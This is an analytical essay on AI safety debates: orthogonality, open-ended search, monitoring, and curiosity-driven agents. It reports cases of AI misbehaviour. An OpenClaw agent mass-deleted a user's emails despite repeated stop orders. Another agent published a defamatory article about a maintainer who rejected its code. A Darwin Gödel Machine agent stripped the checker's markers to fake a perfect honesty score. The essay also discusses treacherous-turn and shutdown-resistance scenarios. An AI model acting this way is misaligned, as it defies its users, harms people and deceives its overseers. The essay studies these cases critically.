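1. The dangers that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe come from reward maximization, which is only one way to build an AI.
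2. In practice, goals and competence develop together, so a mind with a very broad understanding of the world will tend to have broad and subtle goals.
3. People will build and teach the first general AIs. These systems and their descendants will therefore not resemble minds picked at random from all possible minds.
4. So a superintelligence that pursues a narrow goal at everyone's expense is possible but unlikely.

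In a remark that Goertzel quoted in 2015, Weinbaum called the orthogonality thesis deeply flawed because competence and goal "co-evolve and co-determine each other" and nobody can seriously separate them. He agreed that machines with rigid goals would be very dangerous. He compared imposing such goals on intelligent agents to slavery, and he blamed the danger on a narrow-minded science of intelligence rather than on the technology.

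Goertzel's conclusion depends partly on what people do. He wants them to raise AIs that are cooperative by nature, because his hunch is that a cooperative system will stay open to feedback and be less likely to twist its instructions into something absurd. He thinks the goals that programmers supply are useful in the early stages and then left behind. OpenCog, the system he was developing in 2015, had explicit goals of this kind, and he described it as far more goal-driven than any human being. Its successor, Hyperon, is meant for self-understanding, reflection and moral agency. He also wants thousands or millions of people to help develop and govern general AI, and its early work to be in fields like education, health care and science.

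Goertzel doesn't claim that any of this guarantees safety, and his 2025 essay gives no test results for Hyperon. The case for decentralization is easier to assess. If many groups share control, the system is less likely to serve the narrow aims of one company or army. Goertzel admits that open code also lets bad actors make their own copies, though he expects them to move more slowly than everyone else. He doesn't mention that nobody can recall a dangerous system once thousands of people have copies.

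### Where the danger comes from

Goertzel is partly right to criticize reward maximization. Bostrom imagines an AI told to make people smile that paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. That failure comes from reducing a complicated wish to a short formula, and a system that picked up its values over years of dealing with people might avoid it. But a system doesn't have to be a maximizer to fail in other ways. Goertzel admits that one raised like this could still learn the wrong lessons, or turn on people once it was strong enough.

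Evolution is a harder case for Goertzel. Weinbaum and Veitas treat it as the leading example of open-ended intelligence, but most of the species it produced are extinct. Goertzel finds natural selection extremely cruel and wasteful, and cites the replacement of the dinosaurs by mammals as a catastrophic change. He hopes that AI will share evolution's openness without the cruelty. That may be possible, but then something other than openness has to keep people safe.

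In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel gives open-ended systems two basic aims. One is to stay in existence as a distinct individual, in uncertain conditions and with limited resources. The other, self-transcendence, is to grow into something that the system can't yet understand. He argues that no such system would cover the universe in paperclips, because it would destroy itself in the process. But the aim of staying in existence brings back the survival drive in a stronger form, because the system would value survival for its own sake, not just as a means. Goertzel also proposes an aim of helping all other systems, including people, to survive and grow. A system that kept this aim might be very safe, but its safety would come from a well-chosen, lasting goal, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted.

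The same essay grants that a paperclip maximizer may be possible, but classes it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence. This makes it true by definition that no general intelligence maximizes paperclips, but it doesn't make a paperclip maximizer any less dangerous.

### Whether goals and competence develop together

Goertzel doesn't deny that the orthogonality thesis may be true in principle, but he cares about which goals very intelligent systems are likely to have. He points out that the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that.

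Goertzel had debated this in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, the safety organization that Yudkowsky helped found. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), they discuss a superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel calls this goal stupid, and Muehlhauser asks by whose standards. It is stupid by human standards, but an agent that values only Mickey Mouse images makes no mistake in producing them.

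As a first attempt, Goertzel defines a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to arrive at if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals in light of experience. But if "stupid" means "unlikely for an intelligent system to adopt", a goal's stupidity can't explain why intelligent systems are unlikely to adopt it.

Goertzel's other argument, which doesn't depend on that definition, is that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system will probably run partly on processes that no explicit goal controls. These processes may move it away from some goals and toward others. This seems plausible, and people do lose interest in projects without deciding to. But Goertzel says he has no rigorous argument that a system would abandon the Mickey Mouse goal in particular. He adds, fairly, that Muehlhauser has no rigorous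 argument that a superintelligence with that goal could exist.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) continues the argument with Bostrom's example of a machine that only wants to calculate digits of pi. Goertzel proposes an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world different levels of intelligence go with different probabilities of having various goals. This is compatible with orthogonality, since a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible but rare. He suggests that calculating pi is too simple to need a superintelligence, so a machine with that goal would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic. One reader replied that plenty of intelligent people happily spend their lives on pi, proving theorems about it, inventing faster algorithms and building supercomputers to run them. A simple goal can therefore occupy a great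 deal of intelligence, although these people presumably care about other things as well.

Muehlhauser also asks why a system would give up its final goal because it found the goal "stupid", when keeping a goal is usually the best way to achieve it. In the dialogue, Goertzel replies that thinking of a superhuman mind as an optimizer is like a dog thinking of a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog would be right about some of what people do but would miss most of it. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about such minds, including the prediction that they will be kind. Goertzel later took the view that systems unattached to their goals would outcompete those that preserve them.

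By 2025 Goertzel had offered some evidence. He writes that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more warmth, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. But mammals also nurse their young, so their warmth may have more to do with parental care than with intelligence. Humans' wider compassion also hasn't stopped them from endangering both species of chimpanzee. A participant in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* discussion argued that evolution favors cooperative systems and that arbitrary goals tend not to evolve. But animals that cooperate with each other can still harm other species, as wolves do when they hunt deer.

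Goertzel's other evidence is that training can influence the values of language models. This shows that people have some control over a model's values, but not that greater intelligence brings better ones. If developers can train the same model toward different values, that counts slightly in favor of orthogonality. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, further training didn't make o3 reliably honest, but that training included nothing about safety, so the result doesn't refute Goertzel's hope that a good upbringing can give an AI good values.

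### What upbringing can do

Goertzel's point about random minds was a good answer to an argument that people at the Singularity Institute actually made. He recalls Anna Salamon telling his students in 2010 that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, because a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had never published a clear, formal argument for Salamon's conclusion, at least not to his satisfaction.

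This reply works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 argument, because that argument is about the preferences that gradient descent tends to produce. The CoinRun agent wasn't a random mind either, and it still learned the wrong goal. Human influence makes some goals more likely than others, but those aren't necessarily the goals people intended.

Goertzel expects OpenCog to begin as something like a childlike idiot savant and to learn about the world much as children learn from parents and teachers. But Weinbaum and Veitas attribute the relative stability of child development to genetic predispositions as well as to parents, peers and society. Goertzel, too, describes development as an interaction between a child's DNA and the outside world. Parents can teach a toddler to share partly because toddlers already respond to smiles and dislike being left out, and the same lessons would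 do little for an animal without those traits, such as a crocodile.

An AI's architecture would have to play the role that genes play in a child. Hyperon may be Goertzel's attempt at this, but then he needs evidence of how Hyperon responds to teaching, and the success of human parents doesn't provide it. A reader of the 2012 dialogue similarly objected that an AI could be like a person without having human values. A commenter on the 2025 essay accepted that a well-raised AI might become a psychopath, as a well-raised child might, but thought good parenting would still help. It probably would, but a superintelligent psychopath, unlike a human one, might not live among billions of others with similar abilities.

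Bostrom worries about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel proposes experiments on AIs below the human level to learn when agents behave like this, and whether the quality of their relationship with their creators makes a difference. The results could weaken his case as well as support it. A good result would be encouraging, but a weak AI may behave well only because it has never had an opportunity worth taking.

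### Leaving the first goals behind

Goertzel agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about more than his tone suggests. He accepts that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones. He partly accepts that its later goals will have little in common with human values. He disagrees mainly about whether this would kill everyone.

This concession is awkward for Goertzel's own plan. Drift in no particular direction would improve people's prospects with an AI that started out hostile to them, but worsen their prospects with one that started out friendly. Goertzel wants to start with a friendly AI, so drift would help his plan only if it tended toward goals that are good for people. Otherwise it would just make the AI less predictable, and people would be better off if the AI kept the goals they gave it. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel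 says that nobody can generally predict what goals a system will pursue after it transcends itself. If so, it is hard to see how he could know which way the drift would go.

He could reply that cooperativeness is a trait rather than a goal, and that it might last while goals change. A person can change careers, religions and countries and remain easy to work with. *Open-Ended Motivations* suggests that a group of agents may be more stable if its members support each other's survival and growth. It defines a cooperative group as one in which every agent tries to keep the group on its Pareto frontier, where nobody, including the group as a whole, can gain unless somebody else loses. But this is a weak protection, because an AI could satisfy the definition and leave people with nothing. If two people both want as much cake as possible, giving all of it to one of them is on the Pareto frontier,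 because the other can't have any without taking it from the first.

Goertzel also mentions that advanced AIs might go elsewhere and leave people alone, and notes that humans haven't made ants obsolete. Ants as a group have done well, but elsewhere in the review he uses them to make the opposite point, since ants can't predict whether people settling a new continent will destroy the colonies already there.

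### How much "unlikely" can support

Bostrom writes that a "wide range" of agents would seek survival and resources. Goertzel asks whether this means 10% of them or 0.01%, and says that nobody knows enough to answer. His own claim that narrow superintelligences are unlikely raises the same question, and he has no number for it either. In 2012 he told Muehlhauser that he had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but that he could rationally defend only the weaker claim that it might. His final judgment in his 2015 review also rests on intuition.

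He thinks that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping someone else's takes a very strong argument or a lot of hysteria. This may be accurate as a description of politics, but it is a poor rule for a project that could kill people who never agreed to it. Nobody would let an engineer open a new kind of reactor in a city just because critics had failed to prove that it would explode.

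The size of the possible loss also matters. Goertzel is right that "possible" doesn't mean "probable", and that some of his opponents have written as if it did. But if there were a 5% chance that a superintelligence would harm everyone by pursuing a narrow goal, that outcome would be unlikely and ignoring it would still be reckless. Goertzel replies that delay has risks too, because advanced AI might protect people from terrorists with engineered viruses or other new weapons. That could justify accepting some risk from AI, but how much depends on probabilities that he says nobody can estimate.

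### Care that keeps widening

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) presents a related view of self-organization but, unlike Weinbaum and Veitas, keeps goals at the center of intelligence. It defines stress as the gap between an agent's present state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to find and seek that relief. It compares agents by the size of the largest goals each can pursue, which it calls the agent's cognitive light cone. For example, a bacterium manages the sugar around it, and a dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, but people can care about what happens after they die.

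Doctor and colleagues argue that an agent that tries to relieve others' stress becomes more intelligent, because it has to keep track of much more than its own condition, and that it then notices more beings that need help. They propose the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle for AI. An agent with this aim would never run out of things to do, and its growth would at least lead it toward other beings' needs. Goertzel can't promise that self-transcendence would do the same.

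However, intelligence and compassion are less closely linked than they seem. The size of a light cone depends on how far an agent's concerns extend, whatever they are. A paperclip maximizer with plans for every atom in the reachable universe would have an enormous one. The commitment to other beings has to come from the vow, so designers would still have to give the AI that goal and make sure it kept it.

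Even a sincere vow could go wrong. Goertzel's 2015 review mentions Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which machines meant to protect people from harm give them drugs to prevent negative thoughts. If stress is the gap between how things are and how someone wants them to be, an AI can close it by changing what the person wants.

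## The case that removing the objective removes control

Weinbaum and Veitas had no working system to test their theory on, but by then programmers had been building small open-ended systems for more than twenty years. In Tierra, a digital world from 1991, self-copying programs shared a computer's memory and had no goals except to survive and replicate. The designer wrote the first program by hand, but nobody planned the parasites that evolved to live off other programs, or the programs that later evolved to live off the parasites. Some researchers now hope to get human-level AI or better from searches of this kind, and a few of them have asked whether anyone could control the results.

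### Searching without a target

In an ordinary search, a program scores each candidate by how close it comes to a goal and makes new candidates by varying the best ones. Suppose we want a robot to find its way out of a maze, and we score it by how near it ends up to the exit. If a dead end lies right beside the exit, most of the candidates will soon be robots that drive into it and stay there. A robot that has learned the first part of the real route ends up further away, so it scores worse and the program doesn't use it to make new candidates.

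Novelty search selects robots for stopping somewhere new, regardless of how close they are to the exit. It records where earlier robots stopped, measures how far each new robot's stopping place is from the nearest ones on record, and makes variations of the robots with the most novel stopping places. A dead end counts as new only until a few robots have stopped there. After that, robots have to go elsewhere to be selected, and one of them may eventually get out.

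Other methods keep an archive of many kinds of good solutions. One of these methods, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into niches and keeps the best one found in each. A robot that hops stays in the archive even if a robot that walks is faster, and its descendants may turn out to be the best at crossing ditches.

The environment can evolve too. POET, a system from 2019, pairs each agent with its own obstacle course, makes small random changes to the courses, and occasionally moves an agent to a different one. According to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, POET's agents eventually solved courses that were too hard to learn by direct training. An agent might learn to balance on a bumpy course and later need that skill on one with gaps.

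Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented novelty search, call such intermediate results stepping stones. They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious result often look nothing like it, so a search that rewards progress toward the result will discard them. For example, researchers couldn't tell for many years whether deep neural networks would prove useful, and a field that had backed only the most promising approach might have dropped them. The argument applies best to problems where nobody knows the route. If the maze has no dead ends, scoring robots by their distance from the exit works well and is probably much quicker. Searching widely can also take a lot of computation. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins.

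### Three levels of incentive

Lehman also co-wrote one of the earliest papers on the safety of such searches, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). It distinguishes between the ideal objective (what the designer of a search wants), the explicit incentives (what the search selects for) and the agent incentives (what the resulting agents try to get). The ideal objective includes safety, since someone who wants a cleaning robot presumably also wants it not to break the vases.

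In a directed search, designers usually reward the result they want directly, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about the conditions under which good results tend to appear. The designer is like a foundation that wants a cure for malaria and gives grants to curious biologists. It can change the rules for grants, but it can't decide what the biologists will discover. Ecoffet and colleagues think this indirectness may make open-ended search harder to keep safe than directed search.

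They use biological evolution as their case study, treating it as if somebody had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to intelligence, but the process still produced human beings. Human incentives then diverged from the explicit one. People feel hunger because it led their ancestors to eat enough, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. People feel sexual desire because it led their ancestors to have children, but many use contraception.

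From the human point of view, much of this divergence is welcome. Reason presumably evolved because it helped people survive, but people can also use it to ask where their desires come from and whether to follow them. Ecoffet and colleagues list love, justice, creativity and spiritual experience among things a society would cut as inefficient if it cared only about reproduction. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because people escaped the incentives that produced them. A safety researcher could describe the same events as a complete loss of control, since evolution selected for reproduction for billions of years and its most capable product now does something else.

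These descriptions contain the same facts but reflect different points of view. We judge our escape by the values we ended up with, so it isn't surprising that we approve of it. With AI, people would be the designer, and an AI that escaped its incentives might be just as pleased with the result as we are with ours. The escape would be good for the designer only if the agent's new values were closer to the ideal objective than the explicit incentives had been. We can't learn from evolution how often that happens, because nobody had an ideal objective for it.

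Ecoffet and colleagues don't assume that an AI that escaped would have good values. Unlike Goertzel, they accept that the orthogonality thesis has fairly strong philosophical support. They suggest that a search might be more likely to produce agents with acceptable values if there are objective moral truths that any rational agent could work out. Bostrom would reply that a machine might plan brilliantly without being motivated by them. The paper's main conclusion is that the usual approach to AI safety, giving a system exactly the right objective, may not suit a search whose best products might have to abandon the objective that produced them.

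### What breeders can control

People have long intervened in evolution, with mixed results. They turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees, and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues take the successes as evidence that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterward, and the failures as a reason for humility.

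People also kept more control in the successes than in the failures. The fox breeders chose the parents of every generation and kept the animals in cages, while nobody chose which toads would breed after their release. This suggests that people might be able to control an open-ended search as long as they keep selecting and containing its products. But the foxes did not understand what the breeders were doing, and an AI that did might behave tamely in order to be selected.

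Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that would give more direct evidence. In one, researchers would run a search, copy it several times partway through, and let the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies ended up with similar agents, designers would have some chance of predicting what a search will produce. In another, a search would have to find as many new behaviors as possible without ever trying one that makes the robot crash into a wall. This is difficult because a search normally finds out what a behavior does by trying it. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and leave open whether anyone can resolve the tension between creativity and control.

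### A definition based on surprise

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think that any AI able to outperform people at a wide range of tasks will have to be open-ended. Theirs is the definition that Sheth and colleagues adopt, based on how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

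Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops learning will always face a later product that is harder to predict, but continued study makes any given product easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers. Suppose her error in bits is T − t, where an error of 10 bits means she gave the actual paper a chance of 1 in 2^10, or about one in a thousand. After she reads ten papers, her error is 10 bits on paper 20 and 30 bits on paper 40, which means she gave paper 40 a chance of about one in a billion. If she reads the first 30 papers, her error on paper 40 falls to 10 bits.

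A television showing random noise isn't open-ended, because the noise gets no harder to predict once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse couldn't learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, and a sufficiently advanced alien might find nothing new in them. A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, an agent trained on a huge variety of games in a simulated world, began to surprise observers less after about a month.

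One of the paper's main examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. But its objective was always to win at Go, so this definition, like Zhu and Van Roy's, doesn't rule out a fixed objective.

### What a fixed objective lets people predict

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI is dangerous partly because it is unpredictable. People can at least expect a system that learns from a fixed reward to favor high-reward actions over low-reward ones. They argue that open-ended systems lack such a stable objective, and that many actively select for behavior nobody has seen before.

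An objective can make a system's outcome easier to predict, even when its individual actions are not. A spectator can't predict AlphaGo's next move but can be fairly sure that it will win. If AlphaGo were looking only for unusual positions, the spectator would have no idea how the game would end. But AlphaGo meets the definition despite having an objective, so the argument applies only to systems that have no particular outcome to aim for, such as novelty search.

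A fixed reward is also an imperfect guide to what a system will do. The designers of the CoinRun agent knew its reward function exactly and would still have wrongly predicted where it would go once the coin moved. Even a predictable system isn't necessarily safe. The fixed goal of Omohundro's chess robot lets him predict that it will resist being unplugged. That prediction is still useful because it gives people a reason not to build the robot, and nobody could have given the same warning about a system with no stable goals.

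An objective also gives designers something to change. If a robot vacuum earns reward for collecting dirt and learns to burst its own bag to collect the same dirt again, its designers can rewrite the reward and retrain it. Hughes and colleagues point out that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to modify. In their view, nobody yet knows how to steer such a system toward a particular goal without making it less open-ended. The problem affects usefulness as well as safety, because a system left to explore all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems that nobody wants.

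### Why a certificate expires

Sheth and colleagues' other argument is about testing, and it relies on their measure of risk as expected harm. If R_t(A) is the harm expected from product A at time t, and ε is the acceptable limit, certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that:

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Suppose a regulator reviewing an AI that designs drugs will accept at most 0.01 expected deaths per drug. In January, she expects 0.002 deaths from the drug it will produce in February and 0.05 from the December drug. She can approve the February drug, but her approval shouldn't cover the rest of the year.

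Both numbers in this example are January estimates, so the regulator can foresee the problem. It would be worse if she also expected only 0.002 deaths from the December drug, because she had seen no evidence to the contrary, and learned in November that the right figure was 0.05. Describing that case would require a different inequality, R_t(A_t*) ≤ ε but R_t′(A_t*) > ε, in which her estimate for the same drug changes as she learns more. This seems closer to what worries Sheth and colleagues, though their formula doesn't express it.

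They give a parallel inequality for alignment, which replaces expected harm with a measure of how far a product departs from human values. They acknowledge that this inequality doesn't follow from novelty and learnability, because those conditions don't refer to human values. The inequality about harm doesn't follow from them either.

### Whether novelty implies danger

The prediction error in the definition measures surprise, which isn't the same as harm. A program that composes increasingly surprising melodies could satisfy the definition forever without hurting anyone, while a factory that makes the same nerve gas every day is perfectly predictable.

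Surprise becomes dangerous when the harm depends on what people can't predict. An unexpected melody won't hurt its listeners, but a chemist who can't predict a molecule's structure can't tell whether it is poisonous. People can sometimes limit the harm without predicting the result, for example by running a program on an isolated computer or studying a molecule before synthesizing it. Sheth and colleagues take a similar view of surprise. They would allow more exploration in art and games than in medicine or robotics, and their main concern is with unconstrained systems where failures could be severe or irreversible.

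The definition doesn't settle whether people could keep up with an open-ended AI, even though the learnability condition means that people who keep watching the system keep getting better at predicting it. The student whose error is T − t always has an error of 1 on the next paper, as long as she has read all the earlier ones. If every open-ended system were like this, constant monitoring might be enough. But an error of 2T − t also meets both conditions, and it would give her an error of 12 on the next paper after reading ten, and 42 after reading 40. Each paper she reads would still help her predict later ones, but her error on the next paper would keep growing.

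Hughes and colleagues reply, in effect, that a system people can no longer learn from is no longer open-ended for them. They treat the ability to help human observers keep up as a minimum requirement for any system worth building. This requirement is sensible, but a system that failed to meet it would keep running even though it no longer counted as open-ended.

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much more complex each product can be than the one before, which might help with the student's problem. They also suggest keeping the search close to behavior already known to be safe, and giving the system some principles that it must never violate. All three measures would probably slow discovery. Sheth and colleagues also claim that no system can maximize safety, speed and novelty at the same time, which is plausible as a rule of thumb, but they don't prove it. The permanent principles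 partly bring back something fixed. A principle like "never release a pathogen" doesn't give a system anything to maximize, but it has to survive while everything else about the system changes, and preserving it could be as hard as preserving a good goal.

### Replies from the other side

Some researchers think that groups of AI agents may learn to cooperate without anyone forcing them to, as Goertzel hopes. Sheth and colleagues answer that coordination in a controlled experiment isn't evidence of safety, because the same interactions could amplify failures elsewhere. This seems right, since the members of a price-fixing cartel also coordinate well. But the objection shows only that the case for self-regulation is unproven, and a defender could still ask for experiments to test it.

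Others point out that open-ended search can make AI safer, because developers can use it to generate a wide variety of attacks on a model and fix the weaknesses before release. Sheth and colleagues call this an important point in favor of open-ended methods, but add that the risks still need study. People decide what to do with the attacks the search finds here, so we can learn little from its success about an open-ended agent that acts on its own findings.

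Skeptics also argue that constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or remove the creativity that makes them useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that they aren't asking for broad restrictions, and that early work on safety could prevent harsher regulation later. Neither point answers the claim that constraints will fail. If the skeptics are right about that, the natural conclusion is that nobody should use such systems where mistakes could be fatal.

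### An agent that lost an instruction

OpenClaw, the software agent behind two of the incidents that Sheth and colleagues discuss, isn't fully open-ended, but it runs for long periods and can change some of its own instructions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the software adds these instructions to the language model's prompt from ordinary text files, which the agent can read and edit. Researchers still have little evidence about which failures are common in agents like this, as *Agents of Chaos* points out, so individual incidents get a lot of attention.

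The user whose email OpenClaw deleted was Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger the compression that discarded her instruction. The agent then ran commands to delete everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, along with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes, then had to run to the computer it was on. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

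The agent did its damage by pursuing a goal. It was trying to clear every old email from the inbox, and it kept going despite repeated orders to stop. But Yue had only asked it to make suggestions. The goal changed when the software lost part of her message, so a more stable goal would have prevented the accident. Novelty played no part, since the agent wasn't exploring and deleting old emails isn't a new idea.

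### An agent with a changing instruction file

OpenClaw agents often edit their own files without causing trouble. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user recalls finding that the agent had written a description of how the user makes decisions. The user had never told the agent any of this but thought the description fit well.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, describes a worse case in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. After he rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent wrote and published an article attacking him by name. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a social experiment to see whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source software. The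 operator had switched between several AI models and usually sent the agent replies of only five to ten words.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator couldn't say which model had added or changed some of these lines, and guessed that the file had drifted after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the agent wrote some of its own instructions. (The nightly job that Sheth and colleagues report is a clearer case of an agent doing this, though they don't link it to an attack on anyone.)

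Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. If so, it was pursuing a fairly ordinary goal. The lack of a fixed goal may have contributed in a different way. An agent told not to stand down is more likely to treat a rejection as a fight, and the operator couldn't have predicted this without keeping track of the file. But nobody knows whether the agent would have written the article if its instructions hadn't changed.

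### A self-improving system that gamed its score

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to what researchers mean by open-ended search. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with some code for using tools. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies the record of its own failures, proposes an improvement, and edits its code to make a new agent. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system is most likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but even the worst agent has some chance.

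After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original. A version without the archive, which always modified its latest agent, did worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. This is good evidence for Stanley and Lehman's argument, because a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

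Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the system to fix a safety problem: the language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't. For example, it would write that it had run six tests and all had passed, when it had run none. The team's software added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, and a checker searched the model's own text for the same markers, which would reveal a false report. The best possible score was 2. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating, building on earlier changes that included removing fake tool use from the model's output. Agent 114 got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent, by removing the markers the checker relied on, against instructions.

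Here the pursuit of a goal was clearly at fault. The search selected agents by score, and agent 114 raised its score without solving the problem. The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. A system that kept only the highest scorer would have chosen agent 114. The archive kept both agents and a record of every change, so people could see exactly how agent 114 had cheated. In this case the archive made the result easier to trace, although Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems make tracing results harder.

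The experiment is weaker evidence about systems with no fixed objective, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had one. Its agents could rewrite their own code, but not the tests or the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. They also ran in isolated environments with strict time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behavior. More recent systems have fewer fixed parts, such as the Hyperagents described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could invent its own tasks as well, so that it no longer depended on a single objective. An agent in such a system would have no permanent score to cheat on, but it could be judged only by what its designers had hoped for, which no part of the program would measure.

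## Curiosity in place of a goal

An agent that invents its own tasks needs some way to choose among them. One option is to reward it for learning, so that its designers don't have to say what it should achieve. Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023, thinks this would also make an AI safe, because a curious AI would find people too interesting to destroy. His critics think it would experiment on people the way scientists experiment on fruit flies. Who is right depends a lot on how the program computes curiosity.

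### Surprise and learning progress

A curious agent has a model that gives a probability to each thing it might observe next. The simplest curiosity reward is the model's prediction error, often measured as surprise:

Surprise = −log₂ p(observation)

An observation to which the model assigned a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this kind of reward as early as 1991, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

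Schmidhuber also introduced a reward for learning progress in 1991, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed further in 2007 and 2008. After each observation the agent updates its model, and the reward is how much better the new model predicts what the agent has just seen:

Learning progress = log₂ p_new(observation) − log₂ p_old(observation)

Suppose an agent can spend each minute in one of two rooms. The first has a television that shows a black or white screen at random. The second always looks the same, and the agent's surprise at it halves with every visit.

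| Visit | Television: surprise | Television: progress | Second room: surprise | Second room: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

An agent rewarded for surprise at first has no preference between the rooms. After one visit to each, the television always gives more reward, so the agent watches it forever. In 100 minutes it gets 100 bits from the television, whereas the second room could never give more than 2 bits in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on).

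An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward from the television, because watching it doesn't improve the agent's predictions. It goes to the second room but doesn't stay there either, because it can make only 1 bit of progress there in total, most of it early. If it can make 0.1 bits of progress per visit to the garden, it will go there after three visits to the second room.

These figures assume the agent already knows that the screen is random. A new agent might start by treating every mixture of black and white as equally likely. Seeing a black screen would then raise its probability of black from 1/2 to 2/3, for a reward of about 0.42 bits. After 100 screens, half of them black, the reward for one more black screen would be only about 0.01 bits. The new agent therefore also loses interest in the television, but a little later.

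Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) that expected surprise is the sum of how much the agent learns about its environment and the noise that would remain even if it knew the environment perfectly. In the second room, all of the surprise comes from learning, while the television produces only noise once the agent knows how it works.

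The experimenters also trained agents with different curiosity rewards and tested how much useful data each one collected. In one test, the agents chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisy in some squares of a checkerboard. Agents rewarded for surprise did worse than agents that chose at random. In another test, the agents played Mastermind, a game in which a player guesses a hidden row of colored pegs and learns how many are right. The surprise reward worked almost perfectly until the experimenters made the feedback unreliable for any guess that used one particular color. It then did worse than random guessing, while rewards for learning progress still worked well.

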